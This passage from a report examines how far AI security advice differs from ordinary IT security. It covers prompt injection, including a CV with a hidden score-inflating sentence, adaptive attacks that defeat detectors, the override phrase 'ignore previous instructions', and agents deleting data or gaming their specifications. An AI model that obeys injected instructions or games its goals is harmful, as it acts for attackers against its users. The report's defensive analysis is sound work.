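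The distinction between data and instructions would be hard to draw for a CV anyway, because the recruiter wants the CV to influence the model's answer. A candidate who writes "I meet every requirement in the advertisement" is supplying data but also pushing the model towards approval. Databases are easier to protect because nobody wants a product's name to affect what a command does.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the same argument in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) by comparing language models to the old telephone network. In the 1960s, people could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an American payphone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the conversation. The telephone company eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that developers can separate data from control signals in language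 models, which are powerful partly because the data affects what the program does.

Neither offers a proof. David C, describing current models, writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Somebody might invent a model that handles instructions and data separately, but an organisation choosing software this year can't buy one.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

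David C doesn't expect a cure for prompt injection, so he prefers to think of it as a confused deputy problem. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. In the textbook case, a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission overwrote the file by naming it as the compiler's output file. The programmers could fix this by making the compiler check the user's permission before writing.

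A language model has no reliable place for such a check, because it may act on a stranger's text as though the developer had written it. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He says developers should start by assuming that anyone whose text reaches the model can also use the model's tools.

The main protection should then come from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that restricts what the system can do without relying on the model. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to delete its files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them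 either.

The recruiter's developer could apply this by letting the model return only a number from one to ten and leaving the invitations to other code. The hidden sentence could then no longer get the model to send an email or open other candidates' files. It could still turn a four into a ten, because the score is what the recruiter wants from the model. Somebody would have to read at least the high-scoring CVs, which would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save. David C writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

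He also recommends logging enough to spot an attack in progress. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and the early ones may show up as failed tool calls.

He worries that organisations will learn all this slowly. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection.

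### What the agencies have advised since 2023

This diagnosis predates December 2025. The Record, a news site, reported that the NCSC had warned in August 2023 of an apparently fundamental flaw in language models. In a post from the same year, the NCSC called prompt injection and data poisoning extremely difficult to detect and mitigate. It recommended designing the whole system with security in mind, because no model exists in isolation. David C's advice two years later is a more detailed version of that recommendation.

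Very little of this view reached the first joint document, the guidelines that the NCSC and its partners published in November 2023. The guidelines name prompt injection once, in the introduction. They recommend several things that David C would later ask for. Developers should restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, if necessary with fail-safes that don't use AI, and should apply least privilege to the system's functions. They should also be confident that AI is the right choice for the task. But the guidelines don't connect any of these recommendations to prompt injection.

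The 2024 deployment guidance, which the NSA co-wrote, recommends validating and sanitising input as a defence against prompt injection. This works better for a form field than for a CV, because English, unlike SQL, has no special characters for a programmer to reject. The guidance also lists least privilege among its most important measures, but doesn't mention prompt injection there.

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST advises designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model is exposed to untrusted input, because no available mitigation gives full protection.

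That December, David C told readers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" will miss the endless other ways of making the same request. He also told them to be wary of any vendor that claims its product can stop prompt injection.

The 2026 agent guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, including the NCSC, tells developers to validate and sanitise all inputs, install prompt injection filters, and arrange the prompt so that some instructions clearly outrank others. Unlike the 2024 document, it introduces the input controls with a warning that they can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. It also recommends several overlapping layers of security, minimum privileges, and human approval for high-impact actions. The NCSC's interim advice in August, as Mascellino summarises it, was to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

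These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A list of forbidden phrases is the crudest kind of filter, and David C doesn't object to better ones as long as nobody depends on them. The "deny lists" in the 2026 agent guidance are different, because the agencies recommend them as hard constraints on the agent's behaviour. One sentence is hard to reconcile with his post. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agents should consider how far to trust each data source when they make decisions, which leaves the model to draw the distinction that he says it can't reliably draw.

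The 2024 advice is harder to reconcile with his. The NSA and its co-authors correctly claim only that sanitisation will reduce the risk. But a company that followed their single sentence on prompt injection would sanitise its inputs and stop there, even though its model might still have access to the payroll. Between 2023 and 2026, the agencies changed their list of measures fairly little and mainly became more candid about how little filters can do.

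### How well filters and training hold up

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which David C links to, argues that this is misleading because real attackers study the defence first and adapt. For the study, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. They automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and varied the most promising ones. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

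The reported attack success rates for most of the 12 defences were originally near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives results for eight of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
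| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and checks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

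Spotlighting, the Microsoft technique that David C mentions as a way to make attacks harder, stops most known attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for a standard set of fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. People were even better than programs at finding new attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario.

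The conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power and, when they attacked a detector, showed them its confidence that each attempt was malicious. An attacker who emails a company usually gets no such feedback. The percentages also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but combining several did not solve the problem.

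Repeated attempts can also defeat a good filter. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who sent 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. By contrast, a properly written parameterised query blocks SQL injection no matter how many times an attacker tries.

Models have become much harder to trick since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that less than 1% of the attacks reused from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, they wrote 100 new scenarios. In one, a model books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system's reply is meant to make it enter figures in a health tracker. Sixteen AI agents in teams of two shared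 notes as they searched for wording that would work, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, withstood attack in 66% of the scenarios, or 87% counting only the first 150 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood attack in 10%. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three openly published models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each did so in 1%.

Both sides can use these figures. The gap between 1% and 66% suggests that developers can do a great deal about a supposedly inherent flaw, and a sceptic might ask why they shouldn't reach 99.9%. But a developer who trains a stronger model may also be giving attackers a stronger tool. The three Gemini Flash models never got past Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon got through in 13% of the scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself.

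The test was harsher than ordinary use in two ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and they gave the attack mostly harmless goals, which a model is less likely to refuse than an order to delete somebody's files. In a separate test with those defences on and only 25 attempts allowed against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attack worked in 6 of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents. They conclude that developers should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model.

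### Safeguards outside the model

The alternative is to let ordinary code make the important decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two language models. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on this approach. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and picks out what the program needs, such as an address. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would break a policy, for example sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

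A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received it. CaMeL is about as close as anyone has come to a parameterised query for a language model. It completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also doesn't solve the recruiter's problem, since the second model would have to read the CV and produce the score, and the hidden sentence could still skew that score.

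Later tests also favour safeguards in code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter depends on the defender specifying in advance what to block, which is possible for secrets but not for every undeserved score that a CV might receive.

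*AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar pattern with an adaptive attack that needs fewer resources. The detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones, while some defences built into the design of the whole system still gave protection. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. This is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to "deal with my inbox", because that request leaves the model to decide what to do after it has read the emails.

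These designs have faced less adversarial testing than the detectors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody yet knew whether deterministic safeguards would withstand attackers as strong as those that defeated the earlier defences. It proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy and may also try to deceive the person who approves the agent's actions, or to falsify the labels that record where data came from. Code that enforces a rule perfectly can still let an attack through if the rule is wrong or someone approves a harmful action by mistake.

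### Whether an old remedy makes it an old problem

Critics who find the guidance unoriginal can reply to David C that his main remedy is one of the oldest in security. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) summarises the advice as wrapping models in traditional security controls such as identity checks and authorisation. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise count least privilege among the ordinary prerequisites for an agent.

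Even the newer ideas have precedents in older security work. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described a rule under which a program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data, which is similar to what Willison and Bista proposed. CaMeL draws on decades of work on access control and on tracking how information moves through software. Companies also have long experience with employees who are confusable deputies. Some employees will always fall for phishing emails, however much training they get, so a sensible company requires more than one person to approve a large payment.

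The reply is right about the remedy, and it makes David C's position less radical than it first sounds. He wants organisations to rely more heavily on ordinary security, not replace it, because the model can't protect itself. The defenders of the joint guidance largely agree with him on this point.

Being able to limit the damage doesn't make the flaw ordinary. A company that can't cure a weakness has to decide how much damage to accept, while an administrator who has patched a server or parameterised a query does not face that decision again for the same flaw. The recruiter example also shows that limiting privileges doesn't always help, because when the model's judgement is itself the product, an attacker can corrupt it without any privileges.

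Understanding the flaw also changes how people apply least privilege. Under the ordinary rule, an administrator gives an email assistant the access its job requires. If the job is to read messages, search the company's files and send replies, the administrator can grant all that access and still follow the rule correctly. An administrator who understands David C's argument would also ask who can put text in front of the assistant. Anyone with the company's email address can, so the administrator would remove the file search or make the assistant ask before it sends anything.

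"Limit the system's privileges" easily passes the replacement test, since it has been standard advice for web applications for decades. The Willison and Bista rule would also make sense for a web application, but cutting an application's privileges whenever it handled a stranger's text was never standard advice, because programmers could use parameterised queries instead.

Prompt injection alone is not enough to show that machine learning in general has flaws ordinary security cannot fix. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* describes new attacks that exploit the underlying algorithms, in addition to traditional attacks. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists reasons the agency considers machine learning more exposed than traditional software, including rapid development, unusual architectures, very large models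 and heavy use of open-source components. Rapid development and open-source components are common problems at any software company, so they support Lai and Spring at least as well as they support David C.

Research on image classifiers is better evidence. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly used variants of simple, known attacks to break published defences against adversarial inputs. Only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

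## How many of the recommendations are specific to AI

Prompt injection and adversarial inputs might take up only a small part of the agencies' advice, even if ordinary security has no fix for them. The texts are short enough to check. The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners group their advice under 17 headings, and a reader can apply the replacement test and the three senses of "AI-specific" (threat, asset and control) to each one.

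The classification below is original, not the agencies' own, and parts of it depend on judgement. It uses two readings:

- **Strict:** a guideline counts as AI-specific if it includes at least one control that would make no sense for a web application.
- **Generous:** a guideline counts if it asks the reader to deal with AI-specific threats, or to protect, test or control an AI-specific asset, such as a model, its training data or its prompts.

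The other half of the replacement test is whether a measure was already standard advice. The strict reading leaves this out because a measure can be unusual without being specific to AI. Few security checklists for web applications include differential privacy, for example, but statistical offices add noise to census tables in the same way.

### Five recommendations worked through

Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication is the easiest case to classify. The NSA and its co-authors recommend it for access to information and services in their 2024 deployment guidance. Their sentence contains no AI term to replace, and the threat, the asset and the control are all common to ordinary IT systems.

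Two-person control over model weights is a mixed case because it applies an old control to a new asset. Banks and armed forces required two people to act together long before neural networks existed, and the most likely culprit, a dishonest employee, is not a new threat either. The recommendation counts as specific to AI under the generous reading but not under the strict one.

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is harder to classify. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the data the model learned from. Suppose a hospital trains a model on chest X-rays of adults and somebody submits an X-ray of a small child. The file is a valid image, so ordinary input validation accepts it, and the model returns one of its usual diagnoses. To catch the problem, the developer has to compare the image with the training data in some way. Ordinary software, such as an online shop, has no training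 data, so this check has no equivalent there.

Comparing a model's inputs with its training data counts as an AI-specific control because it has no real counterpart in conventional software. A model's answers tend to become less reliable as its inputs move away from what it learned. Banks have flagged unusual payments for decades, and the statistics can be similar, but an unusual payment doesn't make the bank's software calculate less accurately.

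Changes to prompts are harder to classify as specific to AI or not. The NCSC and its partners note that changing data, models or prompts can alter a system's behaviour, and they suggest, as an example of a suitable response, treating major updates like new versions. They do not say that every edited prompt is a major update, but even a small edit can matter. If a bank adds "be brief" to its chatbot's prompt, the chatbot may stop giving a warning it used to give, and the bank will only find out by testing it again.

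Web developers know this problem from configuration files, where one changed line can expose a database to the public. Careful companies test such changes before release, so the recommendation applies an old control to a new asset, a piece of English prose that works like a configuration file. Whether that makes it specific to AI is a close call, because nobody can look up what "be brief" will do to a model the way a programmer can usually look up what a configuration setting does.

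The clearest example of a new control is the ban on persuasive tool descriptions in the 2026 agent guidance. ASD's ACSC and its partners include it twice, once for developers and once for operators. The most similar existing rules cover advertising, and they protect people rather than AI agents. The threat is also new, because an attacker can publish a malicious tool with a flattering description and wait for agents to choose it.

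### The 17 guidelines of 2023

The table applies both readings to every heading in the 2023 guidelines. A "yes" in the last column satisfies the strict reading, and a "yes" in either of the other two satisfies the generous one.

| Guideline | New threat | New asset | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise staff awareness of threats and risks | Yes | No | No |
| Model the threats to your system | Yes | No | No |
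| Design your system for security as well as functionality and performance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure your supply chain | No | Yes | No |
| Identify, track and protect your assets | No | Yes | No |
| Document your data, models and prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Manage your technical debt | No | No | No |
| Secure your infrastructure | No | Yes | No |
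| Protect your model continuously | Yes | Yes | No |
| Develop incident management procedures | No | No | No |
| Release AI responsibly | No | Yes | No |
| Make it easy for users to do the right things | No | No | No |
| Monitor your system's behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor your system's inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow a secure by design approach to updates | No | Yes | No |
| Collect and share lessons learned | No | No | No |
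| **Total** | **6** | **10** | **3** |

Three of the 17 guidelines count as specific to AI under the strict reading, and 13 do under the generous one. Three guidelines involve both a new threat and a new asset, so the counts for those two categories, six and ten, add up to more than 13. The new controls are adversarial training, detecting unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and monitoring a model's behaviour for data drift.

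The ten guidelines that count only under the generous reading apply familiar measures to a new threat or asset. Under the supply chain guideline, for example, companies should hold suppliers of models and data to the standards they already apply to other software. About three-quarters of the headings address threats or assets particular to AI, but about four-fifths recommend controls that are not original.

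Several rows could change. Under the strict reading, a sceptic could treat both kinds of monitoring as ordinary anomaly detection, which would leave only adversarial training. A more lenient reader could add three guidelines:

- **System design**, because it calls for guardrails around model outputs. Web applications also filter what they send out, but they don't normally have to judge whether a paragraph of fresh prose is harmful.
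- **Documentation**, because it suggests model cards and data cards, which describe a model's or dataset's origins, intended use and limits. Other software has documentation too, though rarely about the examples it learned from.
- **Updates**, because of the difficulty with prompts.

The strict total could therefore be anything from one to six.

The generous total also depends on how five guidelines are classified. Those on staff awareness and threat modelling refer to AI-specific risks only as a class, so a reader who required a named attack would exclude them. The guideline on release recommends benchmarking and red teaming models, which arguably tests an asset without protecting it. Excluding these three would lower the total to ten. Keeping them and adding the guidelines on incidents, which mention training for "AI-related incidents", and on users, which mention retraining models on user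 data, would raise it to 15. Even at ten, the generous total is well above the strict one.

Counting by heading makes the guidelines look more specific to AI than they are. A single phrase can be enough for a whole heading to count as specific to AI, and two of the three new controls appear only as optional examples. Each heading also counts once regardless of its length, although the one on system design covers more than a dozen recommendations and the one on technical debt is a single paragraph.

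### The codes in the 2024 deployment guidance

The agencies did part of the sorting themselves in the 2024 deployment guidance by tying some recommendations to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs). The guidance has 45 bullets, excluding eight at the end that summarise it. Of these, 39 are main points and six are subordinate. Fifteen bullets carry at least one CPG code, including 14 main points and one subordinate point. Two more codes appear in ordinary paragraphs, one on who is responsible for security and one on staff training.

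So the agencies themselves link a third of the bullets to the minimum that they recommend to every organisation, but the other two-thirds aren't necessarily specific to AI. None of the nine bullets under "Validate the AI system before and during use" has a code, although they cover digital signatures, version control, rollback to an earlier release and checks on suppliers. Programmers have used version control for decades to record who changed what, and it presumably lacks a code only because it isn't among the minimum goals.

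Some codes are misleading in the other direction. The recommendation to isolate weight storage is coded 2.L, "Secure Sensitive Data". The link makes sense because weights are sensitive data, but the bullet suggests a dedicated enclave or a hardware security module, and few people would expect a small company to have either as part of its basic security. As with the loose uses of code 2.E, the measure is related to the code's goal, but the code doesn't show that the goal requires it.

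A code may also apply to only part of a bullet. One bullet recommends keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources to guard against data poisoning, and considering contract terms for third-party data. Its two codes apply only to the contract terms. Another bullet has a code for detecting threats but also recommends watching for data drift, which is a new control under the strict reading. Sorting the guidance by codes alone would put both bullets under ordinary security and miss the parts about AI.

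The strict reading gives a different result from the codes. Only about three of the 45 bullets contain a control that has no counterpart for a web application:

- testing a modified model for robustness, with techniques such as adversarial testing
- alerting administrators to "oracle-style" attacks, in which somebody learns how to defeat a model from its answers to repeated queries
- watching for data drift

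Spring and Bawa would probably exclude the first, since they regard adversarial testing of AI as a branch of software testing. Either way, more than 90% of the bullets recommend controls that would make sense for other software. This supports the critics more strongly than the codes do, and it is hardly surprising, because the document is for organisations that install a model somebody else has trained. They can't choose its architecture or repeat its training, so they are left mostly with securing the computer, the network and the staff.

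### The appendix to the 2026 agent guidance

Appendix A of the 2026 agent guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners lists 18 ordinary prerequisites, ten for design and eight for development, so the main text should contain what is new about agents. The main text's ten practices for "Privileges and authentication" are a good test of this, because access control is one of the oldest subjects in security.

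| Practice recommended for agents | Counterpart in ordinary security |
|---|---|
| Limit privileges to the minimum for the task | Least privilege (also in Appendix A) |
| Restrict the scope of privileges as narrowly as possible | Limited entitlements (also in Appendix A) |
| Score agents for trust and lower the score after anomalies | Behaviour analytics for users and devices |
| Use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | Short-lived credentials (also in Appendix A) |
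| Check the callers of an interface against groups of users or agents | Group-based access control |
| Demand fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call | Repeated authentication, freshness checks on messages (the latter also in Appendix A) |
| Sign authorised commands and instructions | Signed code and commands |
| Check the integrity of task definitions and constraints | Checksums on configuration files |
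| Make agents prove that they are running unmodified code | Remote attestation of servers and devices |
| Verify identity and authorisation centrally at each request | Zero trust (also in Appendix A) |

None of the ten recommendations is specific to AI under the strict reading, and five closely resemble items in Appendix A. Least privilege appears in both lists in almost the same words. The division between old and new therefore doesn't hold for this part of the main text.

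The generous reading clearly adds one item, the agent's task definition. This may be a few sentences of English that determine what the agent does, so it is an AI-specific asset, even if a checksum protects it like any other file. Trust scoring is a borderline case. Companies already lower their trust in an employee's account when it behaves oddly, but usually because they suspect a stolen password. An agent can start behaving oddly after it reads a malicious web page, even though its credentials and code are untouched.

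The division works much better elsewhere. Under "Comprehensive testing", the agencies recommend four practices, and all four count under the strict reading because they concern how an agent is trained:

- using reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose
- training agents in simulated environments, where they can learn the consequences of their actions without doing real damage
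- generating synthetic examples for adversarial training
- choosing training scenarios about which the agent is most uncertain, so as to find unexpected behaviour sooner

The agencies address the training advice to developers and vendors, and the advice on privileges to vendors and operators. The guidance for a company that buys an agent therefore contains more familiar material than the guidance for a company that builds one. Some of the advice to operators is still specific to AI. For example, the agencies advise them to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, which isn't necessary for conventional software such as a payroll program.

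The three senses don't fully cover the October 2026 playbook for rogue agents from NIST, NSA and CISA. The incidents it addresses arise from the way agents work, but they don't count as AI-specific threats because they involve no attacker. The playbook's ten headings include monitoring for unexpected activity, collecting evidence and notifying the government, and nearly all of them would suit a plan for a hacked website. If "threat" included incidents without an attacker, all ten practices would be AI-specific under the generous reading and, judging by the headings alone, none would be under the strict one.

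### Mindgard's 45 recommendations

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the AI security company Mindgard to do a larger review of AI security advice. For the resulting report, *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, Garraghan (2024) searched research papers, company frameworks, government documents and other sources, mostly from January 2020 to January 2024. He distilled 45 distinct recommendations from the 67 publications he found. Twenty-seven are technical, such as encrypting a model, and 18 are general, such as training staff.

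Garraghan concludes that organisations already follow many of the recommendations, especially the general ones, for conventional cyber security. This conclusion is more credible because, as Mindgard's chief executive, he would have had a commercial reason to stress what is different about AI. He also found that many attacks use entirely new techniques and justify new recommendations. His review supports both the critics and the specialists who think machine learning has flaws of its own.

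Under the strict reading, about nine of the 27 technical recommendations are new controls. One is to have several models vote, since an input that fools one may not fool the others. Another is to remove training examples that make a model's classifications worse. The 27 also include ordinary controls: code signing, vulnerability scanning, virtual machines and encryption.

Garraghan's review cites the NCSC's 2023 advice for seven of the 18 general recommendations but only four of the 27 technical ones. Those four are model hardening, adversarial input detection, security testing and vulnerability scanning. Only hardening and input detection are new controls under the strict reading, and both are among the three that the table above lists from the 2023 text. So researchers had proposed several more AI-specific controls than the agencies included in the 2023 guidelines.

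The agencies may have been right to leave out some of the technical recommendations. Including every new technique would have raised their scores for originality but probably made their advice worse. Garraghan notes that researchers had tested most of the technical recommendations only in laboratories. For example, researchers proposed model distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as a defence against adversarial inputs. Later work found weaknesses in it.

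Agreement between frameworks also adds little support for a measure, because one that appears in five frameworks may have only one experiment behind it. Garraghan found that many recommendations came from a narrow set of sources, and that the frameworks from OWASP, MITRE, the NCSC, NIST and Google overlapped considerably and sometimes cited one another. (OWASP and MITRE are non-profits that publish widely used lists of software weaknesses and attack techniques.)

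### CSET's harmonised framework

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is a larger synthesis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It combines 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into a single framework of 258. CSET estimates that an organisation would need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven existing documents to match the framework's breadth.

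This is strong evidence that guidance documents repeat one another, but it doesn't show how much of their content is ordinary IT security. If thirty documents all recommended adversarial training, for example, the harmonised framework would merge those recommendations into one entry, even though the control is specific to AI.

CSET's framework sorts the 258 recommendations into 34 topics, ten of them under security. These ten include access control, network security, endpoint security and physical security, and none of their titles refers to anything unique to AI systems. CSET puts "Model Safeguards" under safety. A security manager could fit most AI advice into existing categories, although a familiar title such as "Vulnerabilities" can cover unfamiliar weaknesses.

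CSET also gives each recommendation an "AI score", which indicates how far it derives from guidance written specifically for AI. If many AI guides recommend multifactor authentication, its score could rise even though the measure is the same for every other system. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish new controls from the repeated general advice that the agencies' critics complain about.

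In the sequel, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) gathered more than 1,200 resources on how to put the recommendations into practice. They describe AI models and the programs around them as software systems at their core, and say that many of their recommendations build on or come directly from existing processes. They expect some of these processes to need changes for AI. Lai and Spring made a similar argument in 2023, but Crichton, Reddy and Ji were researchers outside the agencies who had reviewed dozens of guidance documents.

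### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as detecting intrusions or managing suppliers. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft that NIST released in December 2025, applies that list to AI. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the draft includes AI-specific considerations for every item in the framework. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026.

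The profile can't be used to determine how much of AI security is new. It gives an AI-specific consideration for every item in the framework, so on a generous enough reading the whole profile is specific to AI. But each consideration belongs to an outcome that NIST already recommended for systems without AI, so a critic could call the whole profile an annotated copy of the framework. Its format does have a practical advantage over the 2023 guidelines, since a security team that already uses the framework can look up an outcome and see what AI changes about it.

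NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems, based on Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. The AI overlays were still in progress when NIST NCCoE's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* promised an update on them at a workshop in January 2026. An overlay could eventually be a better measure than the CPG codes, because NIST has to decide for each control whether the existing wording is enough for AI.

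The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, has similarly used companion guides to adapt its own list of controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The aim was to avoid introducing separate frameworks, according to Digitalisation World's *Extending CIS controls to AI, Agent, and MCP environments*. Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, worked with CIS on the guides, contributing expertise in non-human identities and in interfaces between programs, both of which predate AI agents.

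All these mappings start from existing controls and then look for a connection to AI, so they tend to find continuity with conventional security. An AI-specific attack, such as a patterned jacket that fools a camera, has no obvious place in a list of network controls. NIST's taxonomy starts from attacks instead. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft that focuses on attacks against agents and how to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which leaves no obvious place for an unpatched server.

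## Which weaknesses attackers of AI systems have exploited

Lai and Spring advise dealing with ordinary weaknesses first, which assumes that attackers mostly exploit those weaknesses. David C, by contrast, expects a wave of breaches through prompt injection. Records of real attacks should show which view is closer to the truth, but many records mix attacks on AI systems with other events.

Some incidents involving AI don't show which weaknesses attackers of AI systems exploit. A criminal who clones a manager's voice to order a payment is using AI, but the payment system may not contain any. An agent that deletes a database by mistake causes an AI incident without an attacker. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 entries, mixes deepfakes with prompt injection and research with real events, so someone would have to sort the entries before the totals could help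 identify those weaknesses.

### Flaws in AI software

The largest studies count published flaws, whether or not attackers have used them. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five security researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each flaw and assessed whether the attack needed the model to do something, such as write code, choose a tool or produce output that another program trusts. Only 41 flaws (1.4%) met this condition. They counted 11 such flaws in an earlier dataset of 1,229.

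Under this strict rule, a malicious model file that runs hidden code when a library loads it counts as conventional, because the attack succeeds before the model produces any output. The researchers also excluded cases with too little evidence. These choices are unlikely to explain the result, since model-dependent flaws would be a small minority even if there were ten times as many.

The 41 flaws are serious, and about half have the highest severity rating. In 27 of them, the model writes code or a database query and the application runs it. The attacker starts by manipulating the model, but the damage comes from the application running untrusted text, which web developers have known to avoid for decades. A developer could limit the damage by running the code in a sandbox, even if the model remained just as easy to trick.

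Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They studied 295 security advisories mentioning language models or related tools, published by the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026, and found no new class of coding error. The most common flaws let attackers insert code or commands, or came from loading data unsafely.

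They then randomly sampled 100 advisories for packages used with language models. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory with OWASP's ten risks for language model applications, allowing several labels per advisory. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency (a model with too much power to act) in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Of those 18, 13 also involved excessive agency or careless handling of the model's output.

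The 18% and 1.4% figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Ma and colleagues started with every published flaw in their components, while Shifat and colleagues started with advisories that mentioned language models. An ordinary bug in a general-purpose library could be included in the first count but not the second. Both studies support Lai and Spring's view that AI software mostly has the same flaws as other software, but neither shows how often attackers exploited those flaws.

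For *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, the security company Expel tracked more than 1,250 published flaws in products from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or roughly 50. Expel also counts published demonstration code and a statistical forecast of future attacks as evidence, so criminals have probably used fewer than 50.

### Incidents and demonstrations

Collections of incidents include attacks that exploit a model without any coding error. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports about agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199. Each incident had to involve an agent using a tool to take an action that caused harm or served an attacker. Language models did most of the searching and labelling. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements.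 One researcher checked 30 labels and agreed with all of them.

Only 10 of the 72 incidents in this collection that did real harm involved an attacker, which is too few to give a reliable percentage for any one kind of attack. In the other 62, the agent typically did what its task required and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite connected to the live database.

The collection also can't show how prompt injection compares with ordinary break-ins, because it excludes break-ins where no AI agent takes any action, such as an intruder copying files from an AI company's server.

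*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of 284 attacks on agents in the research literature, found prompt injection and the hijacking of an agent's actions in 38 papers, or 39% of those it covered, more than any other class of attack. The count reflects what researchers find interesting or publishable, and criminals may have other priorities.

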